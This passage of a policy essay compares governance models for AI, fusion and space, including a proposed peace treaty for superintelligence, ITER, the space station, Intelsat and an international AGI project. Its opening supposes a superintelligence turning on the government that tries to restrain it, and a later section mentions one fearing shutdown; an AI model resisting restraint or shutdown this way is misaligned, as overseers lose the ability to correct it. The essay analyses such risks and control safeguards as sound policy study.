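The first kind of war could turn into the second. Suppose programmers build a system to care about all of humanity, and politicians then order them to make it serve one country instead. The hurried changes leave it with conflicting aims and less trust in its makers. It learns to plan wars, wins one for its government, and then turns on that government when officials try to restrain it. Carayannis and Draper (2023), in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, think such political interference is probably inevitable, and expect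 Chinese, American and Russian systems to end up with different principles.

The treaty is supposed to restrain governments through both self-interest and the wish to look respectable. Draper takes this idea from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who studied British and American archives to find out why both countries joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Officials weighed the military drawbacks, but they also worried about public opinion and seeming less civilised than other countries.

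Draper thinks a similar mixture might work on a superintelligence with aims of its own. Some researchers have proposed building AI to pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A peace treaty signed by most countries would be evidence that people want peace, so such a system might question an order to start a war. If it saw itself as a member of the international community, it might also fear disgrace. It might feel less threatened too, since the countries around it had renounced war. Draper suggests inviting a young superintelligence to sign the treaty.

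### The chain of events

For the whole plan to work, five things have to happen.

1. Someone announces a burning plasma, and governments treat it as an event on the scale of Trinity.
2. Fear of fusion weapons and hope of cheap energy persuade the great powers to manage fusion together.
3. That cooperation leads to a peace treaty, which the United States backs and other countries then join.
4. The members keep their promises, even when a superintelligence would let them win a war.
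5. A superintelligence gives the treaty some weight in deciding what to do.

### Has the breakthrough already happened?

In a burning plasma, fusion reactions keep the fuel hot with little or no outside heating, according to Princeton's Andlinger Center (2016). Draper expected the first one between about 2025 and 2035. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, made one sooner, in experiments between November 2020 and February 2021, and physicists published the result in January 2022.

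A larger success came on 5 December 2022. The laboratory's 192 lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to a capsule of fuel, as The Nation reported, and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times as much. The surplus would boil roughly three litres of water. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the reactions released only about 1 percent of the energy used. By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the yield to 8.6 megajoules, which is still far too little to run a power plant.

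The two results fit Carayannis and colleagues' wording quite well. The fuel heated itself and released more energy than the lasers put in, and the US government announced the December result to the world's press. But they probably had something else in mind, because their 2020 paper focused on ITER and private reactors, which are meant to lead to power stations. The National Ignition Facility fires single shots and exists mainly to study nuclear weapons without test explosions. A defender of the plan could therefore say that the real trigger is still to come. China plans to start up its Burning Plasma Test Reactor in 2027, according to Asia Times, and SPARC is nearly built, so Draper's dates could still turn out to be right.

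This is a fair defence, but a reactor would probably be less of a shock than the laser result was. Fusion researchers already expect a magnetic machine to reach a burning plasma, and the news may come from a company talking to its investors.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that fusion had its own Trinity in 1952, when the United States tested a thermonuclear device called Ivy Mike, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production*. An arms race in hydrogen bombs followed. The Trinity test also did not frighten the public, because the army kept it secret. People became frightened three weeks later, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Carayannis, Draper and Bhaneja see an advantage in scientists developing fusion in public and in peacetime, because governments have years to prepare. That is true, but slow and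 peaceful development also gives governments no reason to do anything drastic.

### What governments did after ignition

The laser result encouraged talk of a race. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, set up its own commission on fusion, which is very different from the one Carayannis and colleagues wanted. Its draft report (SCSP, 2025) recommends making fusion a national security priority and spending $10 billion to bring it to market, and its conclusion is headed "The Path to Fusion Dominance". In *Inertial Confinement Fusion Is Key to America’s Nuclear Deterrent*, Creedon, Heinrichs and Remler value the type of fusion used in California because it helps maintain nuclear weapons.

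There was also some cooperation. In December 2023, John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, announced a plan to work with about 35 countries on fusion, and the IAEA's World Fusion Energy Group first met the following year. Like the proposed commission, the group brings ministers and companies together, but it hasn't judged the rival designs or discussed peace.

One disappointing case doesn't prove the idea can't work. The December announcement came ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, a bad time to propose universal peace, and no government had prepared a treaty. Baruch could present a plan to the UN within a year of Trinity because Acheson's panel had already done the groundwork, and a fusion commission might have done the same had one existed in 2022.

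Private companies are a growing obstacle. Carayannis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that persuading them to take part "could be the most significant hurdle", and proposed that national agencies vet companies and clear them to testify, while each company kept its core technology secret. Investors have since put billions more into fusion, so the leading companies need developing countries' money less. But they still need permission to build abroad, so Kaiser and colleagues' proposal for shared licensing offers them something they want. It would also bring in inspectors without waiting for a world peace treaty.

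### Would governments sign and keep their word?

An early column in Prachatai English, an independent Thai news site, explains how the treaty was meant to spread. The United States would take a moral stand, Russia would have to follow, and other countries would go along. Countries such as North Korea could then sign or become even more isolated. Young people would do civic service across hostile borders, with Pakistanis rebuilding villages in Indian Kashmir and Indians doing the same on the Pakistani side.

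The plan depends almost entirely on the United States. No American administration has taken it up, and the present one rejects much weaker international oversight of AI. The treaty could come into force without the United States, since it needs only 40 ratifications and Carayannis and Draper count about 36 countries with no armed forces. But that wouldn't achieve much, because ratification by 40 peaceful countries wouldn't stop an arms race in AI weapons. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026) argues that only global agreements can do so, because one country that builds these weapons gives the others a reason to build them too.

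Enforcement is another weakness. The preprint relies on the UN for armed action, but the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence, the United States and China, can veto it in the Security Council. The treaty also resembles promises that governments have already broken. The Kellogg-Briand Pact renounced war in 1928, and Germany, Italy and Japan all joined it. The UN Charter has forbidden aggressive war since 1945. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact still mattered because it helped to end the legal right to keep conquered land. That is the best precedent for Draper's treaty, but the pact worked too slowly to prevent the Second World War, and a superintelligence war might leave nobody time to learn from the failure.

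The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for the AI convention because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. By contrast, the draft treaty on superintelligence published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, assumes that the agreement will be stable only if its members can check on one another.

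Mantilla's research gives less reason for optimism than Draper takes from it. Reputation generally mattered to British and American officials, but self-interest prevailed on the provisions they found most difficult. Under the Geneva Conventions, governments agreed to treat prisoners and civilians decently. Promising not to use a superintelligence that could win every war would mean giving up far more, so that promise belongs with the difficult provisions.

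Draper accepts some of these limits, acknowledging that one reckless country could undo everyone else's restraint and that the treaty can't cope with non-state actors. In an online discussion of the preprint, he conceded that governments could go on fighting armed groups during a truce and use the pause to resupply, but said that fewer civilians would die in the meantime and that some truces become permanent. This is a good argument for a ceasefire, but it doesn't carry over to AI, where the most important non-state actors are the companies building the systems. A promise not to wage war doesn't commit a government to making its laboratories careful.

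### Would a superintelligence care?

Carayannis and Draper concluded in 2022 that the treaty is probably the only social measure that could dissuade a superintelligence from a war for domination. Their own account of the danger gives reasons to doubt this. They accept that a very intelligent system need not share human values. Evidence that people want peace won't influence a system that doesn't care what they want. They also admit there is probably little hope for much of humanity if the system sees the world purely as a struggle for power. A system strong enough to defeat every country would also have little to fear from disgrace or retaliation.

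The treaty could matter to a system that cares about human wishes but is unsure what they are. Even so, it would see the wars that members fought after signing, and might conclude that their promises meant little. It might also fear being switched off more than being attacked, and a treaty about war does not cover shutdown.

A more promising way to use the treaty would be for developers to train a system to refuse any order that would break it, so that the system's restraint didn't depend on how it interpreted a diplomatic text. But the politicians who, in Draper's account, would tamper with a system's ethics could also remove this training. An outside body would have to inspect the system, and the treaty doesn't provide one.

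### A treaty without the fusion

The two halves of the plan have since appeared in separate papers. The 2022 paper on superintelligence no longer mentions a burning plasma and instead builds on the UN's call for a global ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic. It came out two weeks before physicists published the California result, so it was not a response to that publication. In another 2022 article, in *Peace and Conflict Studies*, Carayannis, Draper and Bhaneja still expect the first burning plasma to open the way to a new Baruch Plan and a peace treaty.

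The AI proposal is better without fusion because it no longer has to wait for a laboratory result that governments may ignore. Dropping fusion also removes the only connection between the two technologies. Cheap fusion power might reduce conflict over resources, as Los Alamos National Laboratory suggests, but a country that wanted a superintelligence to rule the world would not give it up because electricity had become cheap. Likewise, the fusion commission's bargain over patents, money and customers would make sense even if nobody signed the peace treaty.

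## Are joint projects such as ITER a model?

Governments can also govern a technology by building it together. Each member gets a share of the work and the results, and so has a reason to cooperate even when nobody can force it to. The main examples are ITER, the International Space Station and Intelsat, a satellite network founded in 1964, and some advocates of shared control of AI have borrowed from them. All three kept wary partners working together for decades. But they had little power over what anyone did outside the project, where much of the danger from AI would arise.

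### How ITER began

ITER Organization's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025) recounts that Soviet and Western scientists started sharing fusion results in the late 1950s, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Britain's nuclear research centre at Harwell. In 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that fusion research could help ease tensions between their countries. This led to INTOR, a plan for an international reactor. Its teams met in Vienna two to four times a year but never got as far as designing the machine.

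The political push for ITER came in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held their first meeting, in Geneva. Their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion, the last item on a long list. Fusion was a safe subject because it was too far from commercial use for either side to lose much by sharing it.

A year later the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community agreed to design a reactor together. The United States pulled out in the late 1990s after Congress lost patience with the cost, and returned in 2003. China and South Korea joined that year and India in 2005, according to the ITER Organization. The members also had to settle a long argument between France and Japan over where to build the reactor. The seven members signed the founding treaty in November 2006, 21 years after the Geneva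 summit.

ITER's designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. It is an experiment and will not generate electricity.

### Who pays, votes and owns the results

The EU covers 45.6 percent of ITER's construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover 9.1 percent each, according to IFMIF-DONES's *Crossing the Fusion Borderline*. About 90 percent of this comes "in kind", as finished parts instead of money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders its parts, usually from its own companies, and ships them to France.

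The treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), puts a council of the seven members in charge. The council must agree unanimously on the total budget, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other matters, the members seek consensus and, if that fails, cast votes weighted to reflect their contributions. Decisions on safety and licensing also need the EU's consent, and ITER must obey French law.

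ITER's members must share their inventions more freely for research than for commercial use. A member owns whatever it invents for ITER, but must let the others use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion plants, it may charge the others for a licence, but must offer them terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. For technology that a member already owned and built into its parts, it only has to make its best efforts to offer a commercial licence. Members may use what they gain from the project only for peaceful purposes, but this doesn't limit technology that they develop on their own.

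ITER members had to wait ten years before they could give notice to leave. A member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost, and the licences it has granted stay in force.

The ITER treaty took effect in 2007 and lasts 35 years, with the last five normally reserved for shutting the machine down. Experiments can therefore run until about 2037, two years before ITER now plans to start using the deuterium-tritium fuel it was built to burn. The council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by 2036, so one government could end the experiment before its most important stage.

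### Late and over budget

When the members signed the treaty, they expected ITER to cost about €5 billion and start operating in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. By 2010 they expected it to cost about €16 billion and be finished in 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fusion Is Not Free*. A 2016 plan moved the start of operation to 2025. The current plan, from 2024, moves it to 2034 and adds about €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

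Part of ITER's latest delay is less serious than it looks. The 2025 start would have been a brief, low-energy test with several important parts missing, whereas ITER now plans to start in 2034 with a much more complete machine. ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) puts the delay to full magnetic energy at three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the delay to deuterium-tritium fuel at four, from 2035 to 2039. The start is still 18 years later than promised in 2006.

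Nobody can say exactly what ITER will cost. Each member must deliver its parts whatever they cost, according to a European Commission document, so a price rise appears in that member's national budget, not ITER's. In 2016 reviewers approved an estimate of €4.6 billion, but it left out the members' parts, which made up more than 80 percent of the total price, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. The American government's estimate of its own contribution rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2014, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*.

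Sharing out the manufacturing caused some of the delay. One example is the divertor, which removes heat and waste from the bottom of the plasma. Japan makes its outer targets, Europe makes the inner targets and the supporting frames, and Russia makes the central domes. A Chinese-led group will then assemble 54 sections and send them to France. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, explains in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025) that the surface of a part 1.5 metres long has to be accurate to a quarter of a millimetre.

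Other parts arrived with faults. The welding edges on sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, were the wrong shape, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. Workers had to rebuild the edges and replace the pipes, and assembly restarted only in September 2024.

Divided authority made such problems harder to fix. ITER's managers could not simply dismiss a slow manufacturer, because it worked for a member's domestic agency, and design changes had to go back and forth between the managers and the agency. A management review in 2013 called ITER's leadership weak and found that the central staff did not see their own success as depending on the domestic agencies, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. But ITER also blames the pandemic, optimistic planning and the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, all problems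 that a single country would have faced too.

The members accepted this arrangement because they wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Before ITER, factories worldwide made about 15 tonnes a year of niobium-tin wire, a superconductor that ITER needs for its strongest magnets. Nine suppliers in six members made almost 700 tonnes for ITER in about eight years. One central buyer might have obtained the wire faster, but fewer countries would have learned to make it.

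The project has also improved since it reorganised. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the current plan, and expect to install the last in about a year, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

### Why Russia is still a member

The EU has shut Russia out of its main research programmes since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but not out of ITER. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene* reports that three members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 whether the EU would phase out its reliance on Russia there. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that ITER's rules let members leave but not expel one another. Every member, including Russia, would have to ratify an amendment to allow expulsion.

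Europe also needs parts from Russia, which supplies the divertor domes, some of the gyrotrons that heat the plasma with microwaves, and one of the six ring-shaped magnets that shape it. Barabaschi's paper shows that the relationship has grown. The 2024 plan calls for more heating, so ITER is buying at least 40 extra gyrotrons from Japan and Russia.

Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, argues that ITER has become a sanctions loophole that gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses. According to European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), she thinks the real obstacle to cutting ties is a lack of political will, because CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russian state institutions. The comparison is not quite fair, since Russia was only an observer at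 CERN but is a founding member of ITER with a veto. Still, Lapenko has a strong point about ITER's decisions to sign a new cooperation agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June and welcome the Russian science minister in July, neither of which the treaty required.

A government designing a similar project for AI would have to decide whether members could be expelled. A rule against expulsion makes members more willing to depend on one another, but it also protects a member that starts a war.

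### Private fusion companies

While ITER's schedule slipped, private fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion since 2021, according to Energy Live News' *Fusion sector secures record $4.48bn in funding* (2026). The figures come from a Fusion Industry Association survey of 56 companies, 71 percent of which expect a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s, as World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* notes. If they are right, someone may be selling fusion electricity before ITER burns its intended fuel in 2039.

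The companies need investors, so they have a reason to be optimistic. None has reached breakeven, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026). The companies also expect trouble with materials that can survive neutron bombardment and with making enough tritium. ITER could still provide useful evidence on how a large reactor behaves, and it already shares some of its knowledge with private firms.

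Governments also run their own fusion programmes. China, a full member of ITER, plans deuterium-tritium experiments on its HL-3 machine in 2027 and wants commercial fusion by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). Sehila Gonzalez de Vicente of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told Euronews that future cooperation will probably shrink to allies and trusted partners as countries protect technology they hope to sell. ITER has not stopped countries from competing in fusion, and its founders never gave it the power to do so.

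### The International Space Station

Reagan invited Europe, Japan and Canada to help build a space station in 1984, and the United States brought in Russia in 1993. Washington wanted Russia's experience and hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. As part of the arrangement, Russia agreed to follow international limits on missile exports and cancelled the transfer of rocket engine technology to India, although it still sold India some engines. India developed its own version and first flew it successfully in 2014, so the bargain delayed the spread of the technology by many years but did not stop it.

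Fifteen countries, including 11 in Europe, signed the International Space Station's governing agreement in 1998. Each partner keeps legal authority over the modules it supplied and over its own astronauts. The partners try to decide by consensus, and the United States leads the overall programme. They usually pay one another in services, such as launches and equipment, instead of cash.

The partners also depend on one another's equipment. American solar panels produce most of the station's electricity, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit. Between 2011 and 2020 only Russian spacecraft could carry crews there, and NASA paid as much as $90 million for a seat. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of its space agency suggested that the station could fall to Earth without Russian help. An American astronaut still came home on a Russian spacecraft a few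 weeks later, and in 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028.

This kind of dependence can weaken, however. SpaceX began carrying crews to the station in 2020, and NASA has since used American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit. Each partner has a reason to build its own replacement for whatever the others could withhold.

China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and American law still restricts cooperation with it. It built its own station, Tiangong, and finished the main structure in 2022. China did join ITER, and it now has strong national programmes in both fusion and spaceflight, so membership probably mattered less than money and determination.

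### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was ahead in communications satellites, and only the two superpowers could launch them. It could have run the satellites for a global network alone, but it needed other countries to build ground stations and route their telephone calls through the network. In August 1964 it founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, managed the network. The first satellite went up in April 1965.

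Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat began with 61 percent, and the first agreement kept its share from falling below 50.6 percent. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it needed the support of some of the Europeans or other partners to pass important ones.

These rules were explicitly temporary. MacAskill explains in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that negotiations on a permanent agreement began after five years and that it took effect four years later. He thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent and tied shares to how much each country used the satellites. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to around a quarter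 by the 1980s.

Intelsat is encouraging because its strongest member, the United States, gave up formal control by agreement. But this was easier because the United States gained a worldwide telephone network and kept its lead in rockets. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie communications satellites in the 1970s, it tried to protect that lead by insisting that they use the satellites only for experiments. This helped convince European governments that they needed their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The Soviet Union had already set up Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat, in 1971.

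### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want an AI version of CERN, where European governments pool money to build particle accelerators that none could afford alone. For some, "CERN for AI" means a laboratory that would build powerful AI, while Chatham House, a London think tank, focuses on a laboratory for AI safety. The safety laboratory would have its own computing power and test models that companies gave it access to. It could also produce tests, auditing tools and data that companies have little reason to pay for. Supporters of a CERN-like body include the computer scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute.

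CERN gives each member state one vote and decides by simple majority, so no single government can block a decision, and its treaty status protects it from political pressure. CERN took about a decade to build its largest accelerator, but an AI laboratory could grow faster by adding chips in stages.

Chatham House also sees several difficulties. The laboratory would probably not have the best models, so it would depend on companies to share theirs, and good researchers might prefer to work closer to the frontier. Copying models for tests would create more chances to steal them. Companies might gain too much influence over the laboratory. Laboratory tests may also miss harms that come from how people use an AI system.

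Access is the most serious of these problems. Unlike CERN, which studies nature, an AI laboratory would study products that companies own. Governments would have to pass laws requiring those companies to cooperate before the laboratory could do its job well. Safety research still suits a joint project because every country can use the best result, but the laboratory would not restrain a country that ignored its findings.

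### An international AGI project

MacAskill goes much further in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, proposing that a group of governments build AGI together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He takes Intelsat as his model and lists his aims roughly in order of importance.

1. Governments could realistically agree to it.
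2. It would have at least a short monopoly on building AGI, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments, ban some uses and guard its models from theft.
3. No single country would control superintelligence.
4. Countries outside the project would benefit too.
5. It would avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, but it could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei. China and the EU could also join as ordinary members. Members would have to ask permission before using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model. The project could lower this limit as training got cheaper.

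The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the rules, half in equal portions and half by population, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

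If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision, close to the 12.5 that Comsat needed in 1964. The founders together would have just enough, with 67 percent, and the United States could block anything. China's free shares would come to less than 1 percent, and it would lack the veto it has at ITER. Beijing would probably accept this only if it feared being shut out completely.

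The project would have technical safeguards as well as voting rules. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could switch off the project's data centres. The project would also split its encrypted models among the founders. One well-known method turns a secret into the point where a line crosses an axis, and gives each country a different point on the line. Any two countries could draw the line and find the secret, but one country alone would learn nothing. A more complicated curve could require six of the nine founders. But someone has to reassemble a model to run it, so this protects stored copies better than working ones. A government that sent soldiers into a data centre on its own territory might also disable the switch. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns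 some of the chips and can destroy only those.

The design is weakest on its third aim. The United States would decide everything not on the list of major decisions, and training a stronger model is not on the list. A safety policy passed by a two-thirds vote would limit such training, but the United States could block any policy it found too strict by withholding its votes. MacAskill admits that the arrangement underrepresents most of humanity, but defends it as possibly the best that the United States would agree to.

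He expects Washington to join partly for the money, the foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". He thinks such threats needn't be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happened. The threats would carry more weight if American leaders expected AI to improve itself very rapidly, but he thinks they probably won't. He has also become less sure that the project is a good idea, because he now thinks progress may be slower and commercial pressure may be enough to make AI safe.

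### What carries over to AI?

| | ITER | Space station | Intelsat, interim rules | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | EU, 45.6% of construction costs | United States | United States, 61% at first | United States, 52% |
| Important decisions | Unanimous | Consensus, under American leadership | Largest member's vote plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
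| Rival outside | Private companies | China | Soviet Union | Possibly China |
| Product ready to sell | None | None | Telephone links, within a year | AI services, already on sale |

The last row matters most. ITER's members share the cost of a technology that none of them could yet sell, and even so they promised to share inventions for free only in research. Leading AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and armies want their systems. The country in the lead would have to share its income and its military advantage, whereas ITER's members mostly gave up money.

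ITER's slowness is another reason to doubt it as a model. It took 21 years to go from a summit to a treaty, and its members then spent years arguing over designs. If AI advances quickly, a project that needs unanimous agreement on its budget could fall behind private companies before it opened, as ITER may. Intelsat launched a satellite within a year because one member already had the technology and managed the work. An AI project could probably move that fast only with the United States in charge and an American company doing most of the work.

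Mutual dependence carries over better because it already exists in chipmaking. No country makes the most advanced chips alone, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A joint project could turn this dependence into a shared veto without waiting for its members to build new factories. But governments are spending heavily to make their own chips, so the dependence may shrink, as NASA's dependence on Russia did.

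A monopoly is much harder to copy. Intelsat came closest to one, and its members still built competing systems. Those systems did the members little harm, whereas one unauthorised AI project could defeat the purpose of the agreement. The AGI project would need inspectors who could find forbidden training anywhere, and governments that accepted them could get much of the safety benefit from a treaty that simply limited training.

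Joint projects would suit some smaller parts of the problem, such as checking what a foreign data centre is training. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this without seeing the owner's secrets. There is little money in developing one, and China and the United States would both have to trust it. They could design the equipment together, as the superpowers once did with a fusion reactor, while keeping their AI separate.

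## Could separate bodies work under a common roof?

Governments could keep their specialised institutions for fusion, AI and space travel and add a shared arrangement, such as a forum, a warning service or a rule for dividing up the work. This requires much less than a world authority or a joint laboratory, because nobody has to give up control of a reactor or a rocket. Some arrangements like these already exist, but most of the bodies involved can only advise.

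| Design | What goes in | What it can do | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future, a UN agreement | Governments' positions | Record promises and review them | Meetings and new UN bodies | Adopted in 2024, not binding |
| UN Trusteeship Council with a new task | Views of governments, experts and campaigners | Advise on behalf of future generations | Guidance | Proposed in 2021, not adopted |
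| Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) | Scientists' forecasts | Publish them and bring people together | Reports on coming breakthroughs | Running since 2019 |
| Convention to assess new technologies | Evidence about each technology | Judge it before wide use | Findings that governments could act on | On paper |
| Planetary subsidiarity, a rule for dividing work | A problem and how far its effects reach | Assign it to the lowest level able to cope | A mix of local, national and planetary bodies | On paper |
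| Regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies | Members and money for each body | Whatever each body's members allow | Treaties, standards and funds | Exists for climate, forming for AI |

### The Pact for the Future

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) contains the Pact that world leaders adopted in New York in September 2024 and its two annexes. None of the three texts is legally binding, but Russia still objected and tried to add a paragraph keeping the UN out of matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 to set the proposal aside.

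The Pact covers AI and space but never mentions fusion. Its Digital Compact led to the UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but applies only to civilian uses. In the Pact itself, governments promise to keep assessing the risks of military AI. On space, they agreed to discuss new frameworks for traffic, debris and resources through the UN space committee, and to pursue negotiations to prevent an arms race in orbit. The Pact also calls for speeding up low-emission technologies, including nuclear power, and restates every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy. A government could read both passages as covering fusion, but neither addresses the main gap in fusion's rules, which is the lack of routine checks on plants whose neutrons could make bomb material.

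The Pact covers both AI and space but does little else to connect them. It assigns AI to new bodies and leaves space with the committee that already handled it, and it doesn't arrange for these groups to meet. SpaceX's orbital data centres involve both subjects, so diplomats could discuss the satellites' debris in Vienna and their AI in New York without anyone considering the two together.

One part of the Pact does apply across technologies. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform to bring governments and other organisations together during a complex global crisis. The Pact takes up the idea for "complex global shocks", meaning events that badly disrupt a large share of countries and people across several sectors. Armed conflict alone does not count. The definition names no technology, so it could cover an AI system that shut down banks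 and hospitals in many countries, or a chain of collisions that destroyed navigation and weather satellites. This is a sensible way to write a joint rule, because nobody has to predict which technology will cause the crisis. But governments only asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" within the UN's existing powers.

UN member states will review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Pact for the Future a year later. Adding fusion to the agenda then would take very little effort.

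### A new job for the Trusteeship Council

The Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's six principal organs, supervised territories on their way to self-government. It suspended its work in 1994, after Palau, the last of them, became independent. In the 2021 report, Guterres invited governments to reuse it as a forum that would act on behalf of future generations and include participants from outside government. It could advise on the long-term care of the global commons, such as the high seas and outer space, on global public goods and on risks to the whole world.

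Orbits fit fairly well as a commons, knowledge of how to build a fusion plant as a public good, and loss of control over AI as a global risk. People born in 2060 will inherit the debris in orbit and perhaps the AI, but they have no vote on either now.

Supporters disagree about how much power the Council should have. Espinosa and Turk (2021), a former president of the General Assembly and a former president of Slovenia, describe it as overseeing the ocean, the atmosphere and outer space. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* describes a trustee responsible for public goods that include digital access. Guterres wrote only of "advice and guidance", which would give the Council less power, because a trustee can normally stop someone from misusing the property without having to persuade them.

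The Trusteeship Council's membership is a bigger problem. Its only remaining members are the five permanent members of the Security Council, so if governments reopened it unchanged, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States would be the only guardians of future generations. Parliament of the World's Religions' *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* proposes amending the UN Charter to make the Council a trustee for future generations. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 of its 193 members, and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent ones. World leaders agreed to abolish the Council in 2005, but the Charter still hasn't been amended to do so.

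Hale's Oxford University commentary, *Our Common Agenda*, described the plan as one part of a package that also included a UN envoy for future generations and a declaration on their behalf. The Parliament of the World's Religions urged the Pact's drafters to include the Council. Governments adopted the declaration but only took note of the envoy proposal, and the Pact's chapter on global governance leaves the Council out.

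There is still interest in changing the UN. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, called in November for diplomats to begin the groundwork. But governments mostly want to discuss power in today's institutions. At the General Assembly in September, many argued that the UN would lose credibility unless it reflected the present century, and representation on the Security Council was a recurring theme, according to allAfrica (2026). Guterres also gave priority to the Security Council and the financial institutions in a speech on plans for his final year, as reported in NDTV's *We Must All Be Bold Enough To Change, World Won't Wait*.

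National experience suggests that official representation for future generations is useful but easy to abolish or weaken. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman a few years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them. A UN version could start without amending the Charter, since the General Assembly can create its own bodies, as it did with the Human Rights Council in 2006. This would be better than reviving the Trusteeship Council, whose main advantage is its existing chamber and name.

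### Early warning

A warning service looks for problems before governments have to make decisions. GESDA, a foundation set up by the Swiss and Geneva authorities, asks scientists what they expect in five, ten and 25 years and publishes the answers in its *Science Breakthrough Radar*. The 2024 edition drew on 2,100 scientists from 87 countries. It covers fusion and AI, and earlier editions also had a section on space resources, so the *Radar* is one of the few regular publications to have dealt with all three technologies.

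GESDA's fusion forecast shows how hard early warning is. *The future of fusion* (Heilprin, 2025), GESDA's own summary, reports that compact reactors may sell power as early as the 2030s, but also puts the first small pilot plants about 25 years away, or around 2049. The two dates might reflect an optimistic and a typical view, but a regulator deciding when to hire inspectors needs to know which is which. The summary also emphasizes fusion's benefits, calling it a "flagship demonstration of science diplomacy", and does not mention tritium or bomb material. One contributor, Ian Chapman, was then running Britain's public fusion agency. People who build a technology know it best but have reasons to describe it favorably, so an early-warning body should also ask inspectors and arms-control experts.

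GESDA has no power over governments, but it can help start institutions. It developed the plan for the Open Quantum Institute, which CERN now hosts. The institute aims to give poorer countries access to quantum computers. Nothing similar has followed for fusion.

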